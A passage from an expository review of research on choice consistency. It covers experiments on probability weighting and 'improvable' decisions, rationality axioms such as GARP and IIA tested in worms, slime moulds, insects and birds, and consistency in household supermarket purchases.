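Wakker thinks complexity may explain why people weight probabilities, but it does not replace probability weighting. He compares concluding that it does to arguing that humans are not human because they share most of their genes with other apes. He blames much of the misunderstanding on the word "preference". Economists usually apply it to whatever people choose, whereas Oprea, in a footnote, reserves it for what would serve a person's interests. Under Oprea's definition, the claim that anomalies do not reveal true preferences is close to what Kahneman and Tversky had already written.

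Oprea largely agrees about the theory. He replies that prospect theory describes behaviour, and that economists have long disagreed about whether it describes people's tastes or their shortcuts. He offers evidence for shortcuts. An economist who only wants to predict what people will pay for a lottery ticket can use probability weighting in either case, but one who wants to advise them or design a policy on their behalf has to know whether the weights are part of what they want.

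### Three ways to diagnose a poor choice

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) study this question in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, using experiments with more than 4,000 participants and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if a planner who had the agent's information and objectives and optimized perfectly would have chosen differently. They avoid the word "mistake" because a shortcut can be worth the effort it saves, even if someone with unlimited patience would do better.

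Their main experiment had 999 participants, who chose between bags of coloured tickets. Each risky choice had a riskless counterpart in which every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, written as a formula:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| With risk | $25 for certain | An 80% chance of $30 |
| With risk, both chances cut to a fifth | A 20% chance of $25 | A 16% chance of $30 |
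| Without risk | $25 | 0.8 × $30 |
| Without risk, both amounts cut to a fifth | 0.2 × $25 | 0.2 × 0.8 × $30 |

The safer option was worth slightly more on average in half of the choices, as it is here, and slightly less in the other half. Someone indifferent to risk would therefore choose the safer option half of the time. Participants chose it about three quarters of the time when it was certain, but less often when the experimenters reduced the chances for both options. The difference between these two rates measures the common ratio effect.

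Bernheim and colleagues then applied three methods of finding improvable choices:

- Characterization assessment checks whether people understand their options. Participants filled in a table with the chance of drawing each colour and what it would pay.
- Decision confidence relies on people's own doubts. After each choice, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
- Pattern matching is Oprea's method. If people make the same pattern of choices in riskless tasks, where it is certainly wrong, the analyst concludes that it is also wrong in risky ones.

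The methods gave contradictory verdicts on the common ratio effect:

| Method | Choices compared | Common ratio effect, in percentage points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characterization assessment | Correct table / incorrect table | 15 / 8 | Misunderstanding does not cause the effect |
| Decision confidence | Confidence of at least 50 / below 50 | 19 / −15 | Choices that lack the effect are suspect |
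| Pattern matching | With risk / without risk | 17 / 14 | The effect is improvable |

Characterization assessment detects only the misunderstandings that an analyst thinks to ask about. In the riskless tasks, where one answer is plainly right, it missed about a quarter of the wrong choices, because the participants filled in the table correctly and then took the smaller payment. Some of them may have distrusted their arithmetic, because when only one of the two options required a calculation, they chose the option that didn't 68% of the time. Risky choices leave more room for errors that a table would not reveal, so a correct table is weak evidence that someone chose well.

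### When people know there is no risk

Similar choices in risky and riskless tasks are informative only if people make the same error in both for the same reason. Bernheim and colleagues list six possible reasons for the resemblance, and only three imply that people's risky choices could be improved: misunderstanding both kinds of task in the same way, using the same shortcuts in both, or making the same slips in calculation. If people instead mistake a riskless task for a risky one, they will apply their ordinary attitude to risk, and the two patterns will match even if that attitude is sound.

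To test how much this misreading mattered, the experimenters had some participants fill in the tables immediately before each choice. Wrong choices in the riskless tasks fell from 24% to 11%, and choices in those tasks resembled risky choices much less. In the risky tasks, risk aversion and the common ratio effect were as strong as before.

This comparison alone would not prove that misreading was the cause. Filling in the table also makes a riskless task much easier, because people then only have to see which of two amounts is larger. It helps much less when someone has to weigh a certain $25 against an 80% chance of $30. Oprea had foreseen a problem of this kind, that telling people the average payment would shrink their errors about mirrors but leave lotteries as hard to value as before.

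Bernheim and colleagues therefore recruited another 300 people and left out the tables. They presented all the risky choices first, then the riskless ones, and marked each riskless task with a notice in a red box that it involved no risk. They report that the patterns held up well in risky choices and shrank sharply in riskless ones, both when they prevented confusion in this way and when they looked only at tasks that participants had understood. The patterns were also concentrated among people who answered comprehension questions wrongly or who described a shortcut for the riskless tasks in terms of risk.

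Some resemblance between choices in riskless tasks and choices between lotteries remained, and the evidence gave limited support to two explanations for it. People may avoid an option because they are unsure they have calculated it correctly, or they may treat a riskless task as a lottery because this is easier than doing the sum. Neither explanation implies that their choices between real lotteries could be improved. The evidence gave no support to the three explanations that would cast doubt on risky choices.

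These results seriously weaken the inference from riskless errors to risky ones. They do not show that people choose well between lotteries, and Bernheim and colleagues do not claim that they do. They also do not establish exactly what happened in Oprea's experiment, where people put prices on boxes instead of choosing between tickets and formulas.

### What people mean when they are unsure

Decision confidence has a different weakness, which is that someone who says she is not confident in a choice may mean that she could have chosen better, or only that she might not win. Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 new participants to rate eight possible reasons for their doubts, after explaining each reason with an example. Four of the reasons, such as not having understood the options or having used an unreliable shortcut, implied that the participant might have chosen better. The other four, such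 as being nearly indifferent between the options, did not.

For risky choices, the top-rated reason implied that a better choice was possible only 22% of the time, compared with 52% for riskless choices. In half of the risky cases, the top-rated reason was that the person could not know what the chosen option would pay. The same confidence score therefore means different things in different tasks. People who take the certain amount feel confident because they know what they will get, which explains why confidence scores made the common ratio effect look so reasonable.

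The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber have used similar questions to study what they call cognitive uncertainty, a person's doubt about which option is best for her. Enke and Graeber (2026) responded to a draft of the study in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*. They suggest an alternative reading, that the choice may be difficult because people don't know what a lottery will pay. They repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question for those who had given this reason. Among those who called it their most important reason, 74% said that not knowing the payment made them unsure which option they preferred. The rest said only that they did not know how much money they would get.

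They also looked at 948 problems from another large experiment, in which people made each choice between a lottery and a certain amount five times. People changed their answers more often when a lottery's payments varied more widely, as Enke and Shubatt's work on complexity would suggest.

A comparison in the published March version of the study counts against this reading, though not decisively. If the mere presence of risk made people doubt their choice, they should have doubted it whichever option they took. In choices between a lottery and a certain amount, Bernheim and colleagues estimate that 50% of those who took the lottery had doubts mainly because of the lottery's unpredictable payment, compared with 26% of those who took the certain amount. Most of the difference probably reflects worry about the outcome. But people who took the certain amount had no outcome to worry about, so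 the 26% may reflect the kind of difficulty that Enke and Graeber describe.

The two teams hardly disagree about using confidence to detect improvable choices. Enke and Graeber write that nobody had proposed confidence as a general test for such choices, and admit that their earlier papers were sometimes imprecise about this. They also object that economists have not agreed whether the common ratio effect is a mistake, so its link with confidence cannot show whether confidence detects mistakes.

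They propose that many anomalies are sensible responses to imperfect information, rather than mistakes or unusual tastes. For example, an investor may have only a rough idea of how much risk she can bear. If she cannot find out more and does the best she can with what she knows, a planner with the same information could not improve on her choice, even though she would choose differently if she knew herself better. The models of noisy perception treat their agents this way. On this view, the debate over whether anomalies reflect mistakes or tastes would be partly a matter of definition.

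### A pattern that no leading theory predicts

The dispute has mostly concerned why people behave as prospect theory predicts. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, find that over a wide range of lotteries they do not. Researchers had tested the common ratio effect almost entirely on lotteries close to Kahneman and Tversky's original ones. They had likewise tested the choices that Allais devised, known as the common consequence effect, on lotteries close to his. The new experiment links the two effects by means of three choices:

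| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Full | $27 for certain | A 90% chance of $35 |
| Mixed | $27 for certain | A 90% chance of $27 and a 9% chance of $35 |
| Scaled-down | A 10% chance of $27 | A 9% chance of $35 |

The riskier option in the mixed choice gives a 90% chance of $27 and a 10% chance of playing the riskier option in the full choice. Under independence, anyone who takes the safer option in one of the three choices must take it in all of them. In the common ratio effect, people are more willing to take risks in the scaled-down choice than in the full choice. In the common consequence effect, they are more willing to take risks in the scaled-down choice than in the mixed choice.

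The experimenters studied 2,102 people and 20 combinations of probabilities. They found both effects when the probabilities were close to those in the classic examples. Over much of the rest of the range, people were most willing to take risks in the mixed choice, less willing in the scaled-down choice, and least willing in the full choice. This pattern reverses the common consequence effect. According to McGranaghan and colleagues, none of the leading theories, including prospect theory in its usual form, can explain this order.

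They suggest that people care about "upside potential". A person with $27 in hand may gladly give up a 1% chance of winning anything for a 9% chance of $35, even though she would not give up a 10% chance of winning for a 90% chance of $35. In their model, people trade off the overall probability of winning something against how much they value the likely winnings. The researchers built the model to fit these data, so it still needs to be tested on new lotteries.

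Some of the older evidence for the common ratio effect may come from noise rather than from preferences that violate independence. Suppose a person's true preferences satisfy independence, but she wavers at random and so takes the certain option only 80% of the time. Dividing all the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. With the same amount of wavering, she would then take the safer option only about 58% of the time, and she would seem to show the effect. To avoid this problem, McGranaghan and colleagues relied mainly on the amounts of money that made people indifferent between two options.

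However, the researchers estimate that about half of the variation in people's valuations comes from lasting differences between them rather than noise. The valuations also predicted later choices, so a person who preferred mixtures when naming a price also tended to choose them. This consistency suggests a real preference, although using the same shortcut in both tasks would produce it too. Averages also hide much of the variation, since the most common combination of effects accounted for only 15% of cases.

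### What survives on each side

Oprea's experiment showed that people can produce the fourfold pattern and something like loss aversion without any risk. None of his critics has overturned this, and some never disputed it. The close match in size between the patterns with and without risk is now much weaker evidence. He now writes that it plays a minimal part in his argument, which rests on the correlation between people's errors about mirrors and their prices for lotteries. That correlation persists among participants who made no errors on the comprehension questions. But misreading, inattention and the difficulty of the task could all contribute to it, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

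His critics have shown that many attentive people treat a lottery differently from a guaranteed payment equal to the lottery's average payout, as one would expect if they have genuine attitudes to risk. But this does not show that the prices they put on lotteries accurately reflect those attitudes.

Evidence from outside the mirror experiments is also mixed. Oprea cites studies in which probability weighting and the Allais paradox weakened or disappeared as people gained experience, which is hard to explain if these patterns reflect settled tastes. But Enke and Graeber cite 2024 work by Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and co-authors, who concluded that the common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences.

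Bernheim and colleagues argue that, for a policymaker, wrongly declaring a choice improvable is worse than missing one that is, because the diagnosis can justify overruling what someone freely chose. Suppose a woman pays $5 for insurance against a 10% chance of losing $25. A regulator who thinks she has misjudged the odds might ban the policy, while one who thinks she values peace of mind would leave her alone. Neither regulator could work out who is right from her understanding of the terms, her confidence in the purchase or the errors she makes about boxes of money.

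## Animal experiments and the argument that simpler minds are more consistent

In 2013 Keith Stanovich argued from studies of animals that their choices are largely consistent because their minds are simple. An animal that notices little about a choice beyond the food on offer has few reasons to treat the same food differently on two occasions. His view is close to the reverse of what we would expect if people break the axioms because their brains are limited, since animals with smaller brains should then break them more often.

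### Three ways for a richer mind to be inconsistent

People notice the context of a choice as well as the options. Someone who finds $2 on the pavement will pick it up, but she may refuse $2 as her share of $10 that a stranger has divided unfairly. An experimenter who records only amounts of money will see her preference between $2 and nothing reverse.

Economists study such refusals with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. People often reject low offers as unfair, so proposers usually make fair ones. In *Cognition and Rationality*, the philosopher António Zilhão describes a version for chimpanzees that Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello devised in 2007. The chimpanzees almost always made selfish offers and almost always accepted any offer above zero.

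Stanovich's second reason is that things can have symbolic value for people. For example, a woman might refuse to sell her wedding ring for $5,000 but not be willing to pay $500 for an identical one in a shop. Her ring stands for her marriage, but an experimenter who lists both as "gold ring" will find that she puts two very different values on the same object.

People also have desires about their own desires, and chimpanzees presumably do not. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish he did not want one. If he sometimes acts on the craving and sometimes on the wish, he may buy a packet in the morning and that afternoon pay for a course to help him quit.

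The ultimatum game is weak evidence that chimpanzees are more consistent than people. An agent can pursue either food or fair treatment without violating any axiom. A person who refuses an unfair offer of $2 but would pick up $2 from the pavement contradicts herself only if the two are the same option, and the same goes for the two rings. Describing the options in more detail removes the contradiction, as it does for the guest who leaves the largest slice of cake. The smoker's conflict is harder to remove this way, because his conflicting preferences are about the same cigarettes.

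### Does evolution make animals consistent?

Zilhão replies that Stanovich's argument conflates different senses of rationality, which Kacelnik had distinguished. In Zilhão's reconstruction, Stanovich starts from the idea that evolution has made all animals good at serving their fitness, and that this also makes choices consistent in other animals but not in humans. Since human minds are much more complex, Stanovich concludes that complexity must cause the inconsistency. This inference works only if serving one's fitness normally leads to consistent choices, so that humans are an exception that needs explaining.

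Zilhão accepts this link only in a trivial sense. An animal that always maximizes its fitness always maximizes something, but an experimenter sees it choose between foods, not between levels of fitness. The best food for a bird may depend on how hungry it is, so the food choices of a bird that always maximizes its fitness can seem inconsistent.

One of the studies he cites found this in starlings. In 2004 Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik reported that adding a poor option changed the birds' choices between two better ones, but only when the poor option also changed how hungry they were. An experimenter can describe a new option to a person, but a bird has to try it repeatedly to learn about it, and gets less to eat if the option is poor. If the description of each option includes the bird's hunger, the contradiction disappears. But Zilhão warns that biologists who make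 enough adjustments of this kind could call any behaviour consistent.

He concludes that animals are no better than humans at choosing rationally. He argues against assuming that evolution makes animals consistent by default, but he doesn't settle whether a simpler mind makes consistency easier. Experiments are needed to answer that question, and some of the most detailed ones use a worm.

### A worm that satisfies GARP

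The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (2023), Katzen, Chung and colleagues tested whether its choices satisfy GARP. They clamped each worm by the middle of its body, leaving its head free to swing between two streams of liquid. One stream contained bacteria on which worms grow fast, and the other a kind on which they grow a little more slowly. Worms swallow bacteria by pumping their throats, and the researchers used electrodes to count the pumps for 12 minutes.

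In this experiment, pumps take the place of money. The price of a food is the number of pumps a worm needs to swallow a given number of bacteria, so halving the density of the bacteria doubles the price. The worm has a budget because it cannot use the same pump in both streams.

Katzen and colleagues offered the worms two foods at seven combinations of prices and budgets. At equal prices, the worms spent most of their pumps on the better food. When its price was very high, they spent most of their pumps on the other food. The worms' average choices did not violate GARP.

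However, random choices would have passed this test 87% of the time. Each worm faced only one of the seven combinations, so the test compares the averages of different groups and cannot show that any single worm is consistent. To address this low power, the researchers fitted a curve to the worms' choices and used it to predict what worms would do on a harder set of 11 budgets, which random choices pass only 6% of the time. The predicted choices passed at least 98% of the time, but no worms have been tested on the harder set.

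The curve passes so easily because it always rises, meaning that the worms spend a larger share of their pumps on a food as it becomes relatively cheaper. Katzen and colleagues prove that with two goods, any agent who behaves like this satisfies GARP. Every violation with two goods involves spending a smaller share on a good when it is relatively cheaper. To violate GARP, the shopper with $10 a day for apples and rolls had to spend more than two thirds of her money on apples on Monday, when they were expensive, and less than one third on Tuesday, when they were cheap.

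A worm can follow such a rule without calculating anything. Katzen and colleagues found that worms pump at about the same speed in both streams, so what they eat depends almost entirely on how long they keep their heads on each side. A few sensory neurons that bend the head further towards the better side could be enough to make this kind of choice consistent.

Nobody knows what the worms are maximizing, if anything. A worm maximizing its intake of the better food, or of food overall, would have stayed in one stream. So would a worm maximizing its growth rate, because the two foods differ much less in quality than they did in density. The worms may benefit from a mixed diet or from checking both streams for something better, but they may also be unable to stop swinging their heads. Their choices are consistent in the economic sense, but whether those choices improve their fitness is unclear.

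### Violations from shared neurons

Two teams published evidence in 2019 that the same species violates other axioms. In *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization*, Cohen, Teichman and colleagues put a few hundred worms at a time in the middle of a plate with drops of attractive odours around them. An anaesthetic at each drop kept the worms at the first one they reached. The researchers compared the ratio of worms that went to odour A to those that went to a slightly less attractive odour B, with and without a third odour C. Under IIA, the third odour should not change this ratio, and for most combinations it did not.

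The ratio changed when C activated a neuron that also detects A, but none that detects B. For example, the neurons AWC-ON and AWC-OFF both detect benzaldehyde, while a different pair, the AWA neurons, detects pyrazine. When Cohen and colleagues added butanone, which only AWC-ON detects, fewer worms chose benzaldehyde over pyrazine. With some other odours of the same kind, the worms' preference between A and B reversed.

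Cohen and colleagues explain this by divisive normalization, the scaling down of responses that Louie and colleagues used to explain human choices, but here it happens within single neurons. In a simplified version, a neuron's response to an odour is the odour's strength divided by one plus the total strength of all the odours that the neuron detects. The worm judges an odour by the average response of the neurons that detect it. Suppose A has a strength of 3, B of 2 and C of 4:

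| | Signal for A | Signal for B | Signal for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A and B present | 0.75 | 0.67 | – |
| C added, in a normal worm | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| C added, in a worm with two AWC-ON neurons | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Adding C halves AWC-ON's response to A but leaves AWC-OFF's response unchanged. The signal for A drops below the signal for B, although C is less attractive than A or B.

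The researchers tested this explanation with mutant worms that have a second AWC-ON neuron in place of AWC-OFF. As the model predicts, these worms violated IIA more strongly and at lower concentrations of the third odour. When A was an odour that both pairs of neurons detect, so that AWC-ON contributed only a quarter of the signal, normal worms showed no consistent violations.

They also considered whether the violations might be useful, since benzaldehyde and butanone together could be the smell of something worms should avoid. But worms were more attracted to a drop containing both odours than to benzaldehyde alone, by about as much as expected from adding the two attractions together.

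The model is less successful at explaining why pentanedione, which activates AWC-OFF, has no such effect on the choice between benzaldehyde and pyrazine. Cohen and colleagues have to assume that AWC-ON matters more than AWC-OFF when a worm smells benzaldehyde. They then predicted that pentanedione would cause a weak violation if they replaced benzaldehyde with isoamyl alcohol, for which the two neurons seem to matter about equally. They found this violation, but it was statistically significant only at the highest concentration.

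Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019), in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, searched for cycles on a larger scale. They tested every pair from a set of 28 options, made up of different doses of seven chemicals and a blank. In more than 85% of pairs, worms preferred the option that had attracted more of them when it was the only chemical on the plate. Of the 243 sets of three different chemicals that the researchers could classify with confidence, only 3% produced a full cycle. In the clearest cycle, worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

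Choices pooled across worms can form a cycle even if every worm has a transitive ranking. Iwanir and colleagues therefore retested the minority of worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. Most of them chose diacetyl the second time, so they did not simply have a different fixed ranking. The retest cannot rule out that each worm switches between several transitive rankings, but the researchers also had more direct evidence of what causes the cycle.

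When the air above the plate smelled faintly of diacetyl, worms that would normally approach trimethylthiazole began to avoid it. A background of trimethylthiazole did not affect their attraction to diacetyl. The AWA neurons seem to be responsible. Worms without working AWA neurons always avoid trimethylthiazole, so AWA must attract worms to it while other neurons repel them. Diacetyl weakens AWA's response to trimethylthiazole, leaving the repulsion stronger than the attraction. Mutants that lack AWA's receptor for diacetyl continued to approach trimethylthiazole even when diacetyl was in the air.

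The same three chemicals also produced violations of IIA and regularity. When the third option was a blank, about twice as many worms chose isoamyl alcohol as diacetyl. When Iwanir and colleagues replaced the blank with trimethylthiazole, only about 10% of worms chose the new chemical, but more than half chose diacetyl, about twice as many as chose isoamyl alcohol.

None of this contradicts the GARP result. Katzen and colleagues never offered a third food, so their test could not have revealed a violation of IIA or a cycle among three options. A worm can trade off two foods consistently and still change its choice between them when it smells a third. Both Cohen and colleagues and Iwanir and colleagues agree that worms choose consistently in most cases.

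Both hypotheses about the cause of violations fit these experiments to some extent. If a separate neuron detected each odour, the odours could not interfere with one another, so the violations come from a shortage of neurons. But Cohen and colleagues suggest that worms may have given up some consistency in their choices to recognize many odours, because each neuron has to detect several of them. A worm that could smell only two odours would not have this problem. Bringing in a second pair of neurons did not cause violations as long as the third odour affected A and B equally, so the number of neurons involved is not what matters.

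### Slime moulds, bees, birds and ants

The yellow slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell that has no neurons and creeps towards food. Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, used it to ask whether brains are why animals judge options by comparing them. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, starved slime moulds chose their favourite of two foods much more often after the researchers added a third, worse food. This violates IIA, and the cause cannot be symbols, a sense of fairness or desires about desires.

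Bees and birds also violate the axioms. In *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002) found that adding a third option changed both species' relative preference between the original two. More than a decade before Stanovich, they wrote that evolution does not make animals immune to such effects. In *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* (2002), seven hummingbirds violated regularity, six of them by choosing the best option more often when a third, worse option was present.

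Other birds show milder effects. Bateson (2002) let starlings choose among options that differed in how much the number of food pellets varied. The starlings violated neither transitivity nor regularity, but they preferred their favourite to their second choice more strongly when a third option was present.

An animal's consistency seems to depend on how many features it has to weigh. Bateson cites earlier experiments in which gray jays and honeybees violated weak stochastic transitivity when the options differed in two features. By contrast, *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime mould research, reports that the moulds consistently choose the better of two options that differ only in calories, temperature or light. This gives some support to a modest version of Stanovich's argument. An animal that responded only to calories could not develop cyclic preferences by trading calories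 off against danger. But a slime mould can respond to both food and light, so even a simple agent can face such tradeoffs.

In ants, researchers can compare the choices of individuals with those of a colony. When a colony of *Temnothorax* ants needs a new home, scouts inspect possible nest sites and recruit others to the ones they like. In 2011 Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt reported that single ants violated IIA when they had to compare nests themselves, but colonies did not. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* likewise describes these colonies as immune to such violations in some situations.

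Colonies are probably more consistent than single ants because most of their scouts visit only one nest. A scout cannot be influenced by nests she has not seen, and the colony still tends to end up in the best nest because good nests attract recruits faster. An ant choosing alone sees more of the options than most scouts do. Her inconsistency fits Stanovich's view, but the colony's consistency does not, because the colony gathers more information than any single ant.

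### When inconsistent choices serve fitness

Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed in 2007 that an animal can maximize its fitness and still choose intransitively. An animal's options affect how well it will eat later as well as now, so the value of a food can depend on the alternative. For example, trying for a large but uncertain meal is less risky for a hungry bird when the alternative is a reliable food that will still be there if the attempt fails.

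*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) similarly argues that an animal that maximizes its rate of food gain can violate transitivity and IIA, because a food may soon disappear or a better one may reappear. BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* describes a cycle in which the best policy is to prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C.

The following example produces the same cycle with fixed times instead of the model's probabilities. A bird wants to eat as much as it can of the food in front of it.

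| Food | Amount | Time needed to eat it | Time until it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 grams | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| B | 3 grams | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| C | 4 grams | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |

- Between A and B, the bird can eat only one before the other disappears, so it takes B, the larger.
- Between B and C, it can again eat only one, so it takes C.
- Between A and C, it eats A first, because C will still be there two minutes later. It gets 6 grams in all, but would get only 4 if it started with C.

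An observer who records only the first food the bird eats sees a cycle. If all three foods are present, the bird again starts with A and then eats C. Adding C to the choice between A and B therefore makes the bird switch from B to A, which violates IIA and regularity. These violations disappear if the observer treats each whole meal as an option, since the bird always picks the meal with the most food.

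More computing power would not change this bird's behaviour, because it already makes the best choice every time. A bird that looked only at the size of each food would choose C over B, B over A and C over A. Its choices would be transitive, but it would eat less. In this example, the first bird's choices look inconsistent because it has a richer representation of the future.

It is harder to know whether real violations arise in this way. In a laboratory the food usually doesn't disappear, but animals may still follow rules that evolved where it did. Cohen and colleagues accept this as a possible explanation for their worms' behaviour, because biologists know little about how the species lives in the wild. To test it, researchers would have to measure how often foods vanish and reappear in an animal's natural habitat, and work out the best policy before looking at the animal's choices. Zilhão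 repeats Kacelnik's warning that biologists otherwise argue in a circle, by assuming that whatever an animal prefers maximizes its fitness and then concluding that its preferences maximize fitness.

### Comparing species

Experiments on slime moulds and worms show that an agent can violate IIA without a rich inner life and satisfy GARP without a large brain. Stanovich's three reasons could still explain why people commit additional violations that no worm could commit, but to show this, researchers would need evidence that people are less consistent than animals on comparable tests.

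Researchers do not know whether simpler minds are more consistent, because the tests differ too much. In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, 36 of 40 female fish had transitive preferences among three males, but about 30 would have done so if they had chosen at random. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* set a much harder test, with females from ten strains, and Katzen and colleagues report that the male flies' choices ranked them in a transitive order. Experimenters who study people often pick problems because they expect violations. They also describe lotteries in words and numbers, which they cannot do with animals.

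Humans and animals may not differ in how often they violate transitivity. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* notes that analyses of many data sets have found relatively few violations in either. A difference in consistency between two species could also reflect how much each wanted the food. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* found that the same monkeys chose more consistently when hungry than when full.

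Brain size also does not show how rich an animal's representation is. An ant that has visited two nests represents more options than an ant that has visited one, although their brains are the same size. Experiments that change what animals can detect or compare within a single species are therefore more informative than comparisons between species. The mutant worms are the best example, because the researchers changed a single pair of neurons and could predict which choices would become less consistent.

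Experimenters can do something similar with people, though much more crudely. Stanovich cites a 2006 study in which Daria Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the prefrontal cortex while people played the ultimatum game. These people accepted more low offers, which brought them closer to the chimpanzees. If the pulses weakened their ability to act on a sense of fairness, they had one less consideration to reconcile with the money. But accepting low offers does not show that someone's choices are consistent. To test Stanovich's argument, an experimenter would also have to check whether people under the same treatment make fewer cyclic choices.

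## Purchases and household finances, and what inconsistency costs

In experiments, people make inconsistent choices among snacks, tokens and lotteries. Economists have used supermarket records to study whether people are inconsistent when they spend their own money. They can also use these records to estimate what the inconsistency costs.

### How much shoppers waste

Most of the American households that Echenique and colleagues studied violated GARP, but only rarely. The median household had two contradictory pairs among its 325 pairs of four-week periods. The average money pump was about 6%, or $12.80 of a typical monthly food bill of $213. Two violations involve at most four periods, so the loss is about $50 over two years, less than 1% of the food bill.

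Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, report a far larger figure. In a year of barcode scans from 1,664 Danish households, they found an average efficiency of 0.51 on Afriat's index (the CCEI), as if households wasted about half of their day-to-day budgets.

| Data | Observations per household | Goods | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echenique and colleagues, United States | 26 four-week periods | Brands in 14 categories | 0.98 |
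| Chen and colleagues, China | 24 months | Meat and vegetables | 0.95 |
| Crawford and Pless, Denmark | About 129 shopping days | Individual barcodes | 0.51 |

Crawford and Pless attribute most of the difference to the number of observations. More days give a household more chances to contradict itself, and monthly totals can hide daily mistakes. Their explanation is plausible, but using daily data also produces contradictions that may not be real.

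One problem is that about 98% of the prices needed for the test were missing, because the average household bought about 490 different products in the year but only eight on a typical trip. Crawford and Pless filled each gap with a random draw from the prices at which people had bought that product, calculated the CCEI, and averaged the results of 1,000 rounds. Suppose a household buys coffee for $8 on Monday and tea for $8 on Tuesday, and each product sometimes sells for $4. If the draws put tea at $4 on Monday and coffee at $4 on Tuesday, the household seems to have contradicted itself, with a CCEI of 0.5, even though both products may actually have cost $8 on both days. Averaging over many rounds does not solve this, because every round can contain its own false contradictions.

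Storage is another problem, because a family that bought coffee on Monday may not want more on Tuesday at any price. Echenique and colleagues grouped purchases into four-week periods partly for this reason. GARP allows a household to want more on some days than on others, but a full cupboard also changes which products the household wants, which a single stable utility function for each day's shopping cannot capture. The figure of 0.51 is therefore poor evidence that households waste half their budgets.

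In both countries, most violations were direct contradictions between two baskets. All but one of the American households that violated GARP did so within a single pair of periods. In Denmark, allowing for longer chains of preference changed a household's score in an average of 7.7% of the rounds. Cycles of three or more baskets, which worry theorists of transitivity most, seem to add little to the inconsistency in shopping.

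### Worried shoppers

The Danish shoppers also answered a questionnaire about self-control, stress, planning and money. Crawford and Pless condensed the answers into seven scales and compared them with the efficiency scores. Two scales predicted greater consistency after the researchers accounted for age, income, education and other circumstances. One measured stress and anxiety, and the other financial concerns, such as wanting to save more or having too much debt. A household one unit higher on either scale had an efficiency score about 0.017 higher.

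Crawford and Pless suggest that worried people pay closer attention to prices because shopping is one part of life they can control. This explanation would fit the experimental evidence that attention reduces violations. But in a study by Supreet Kaur and colleagues, easing workers' financial worries made them more productive in manufacturing. Both findings could hold if worry distracts people at work but makes them more careful when they shop.

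The association is weak, however. The scales and household characteristics together account for only about 10% of the variation in scores, and the researchers did not change anyone's level of worry. Anxious households may also shop less often or buy fewer products, which would give them fewer chances to violate GARP. Crawford and Pless left the number of purchases out of their main analysis because it depends on the same circumstances as the scores, but they report that including it made little difference. They also argue that the scores would not be related to people's emotions if they were just an artefact of daily data. That is a reason to think the scores contain some information about the households, but it does not make the estimate of wasted money more accurate.

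### The same people in a shop and an experiment

If consistency is a general ability, people who show it in one setting should also show it in others. Chen and colleagues tested this with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. Each customer divided 100 tokens between two accounts in 22 rounds with varying exchange rates, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. The researchers compared these choices with two years of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases.

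The average CCEI was almost the same in both settings, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But how consistent someone was in one setting did not predict how consistent she was in the other. The correlation was close to zero on all four indices that Chen and colleagues calculated.

The difference between risky choices and food choices does not fully explain this. In an experiment, another 302 customers did the risky token task, shared money with a stranger, and divided a budget between ham and tomatoes. The correlation between their scores was 0.41 for risk and sharing, 0.31 for risk and food, and 0.25 for sharing and food.

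Part of the explanation may be that supermarket scores are unreliable. When Chen and colleagues split four years of purchases into two pairs of years, the correlation between customers' scores in the two halves was only 0.11 to 0.19, which limits how well the scores can predict anything else. They also shuffled each person's pattern of spending between budgets to test whether real choices were more consistent than random choices based on the same spending habits. In the experiment, 77% of people clearly passed this test, compared with only 23% in the supermarket data.

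The agreement between the experimental tasks may not reflect a general skill either, because a simple habit can make the same person look consistent in several tasks with similar screens. About a quarter of participants stayed near the middle of the range when the two exchange rates were similar. Of those who did this with risky accounts, 45% also did it when sharing money, compared with 20% of everyone else. In the supermarket, by contrast, customers who shopped most often were the most consistent, and scores on a short intelligence test made no difference.

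### Budgets and tastes that nobody observes

In an experiment, the researcher sets the budget. With household data, economists treat what a shopper spent on meat and vegetables each month as her budget for them, and have to assume that her taste for these foods does not depend on her other purchases. Suppose she eats less pork at home in months when she often dines out. If pork happens to be cheap in those months, her choices may appear inconsistent even though her preferences are consistent.

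Tastes can also change. To look for such changes, Chen and colleagues combined purchases from two seasons and checked whether they were less consistent than purchases within each season. Combining spring and winter lowered the average CCEI by 0.012, compared with 0.010 for combining two random sets of months of the same size. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, so seasonal tastes can explain very little of the inconsistency. A new baby or a doctor's advice could change a family's tastes much more, and a comparison of seasons would not detect that change.

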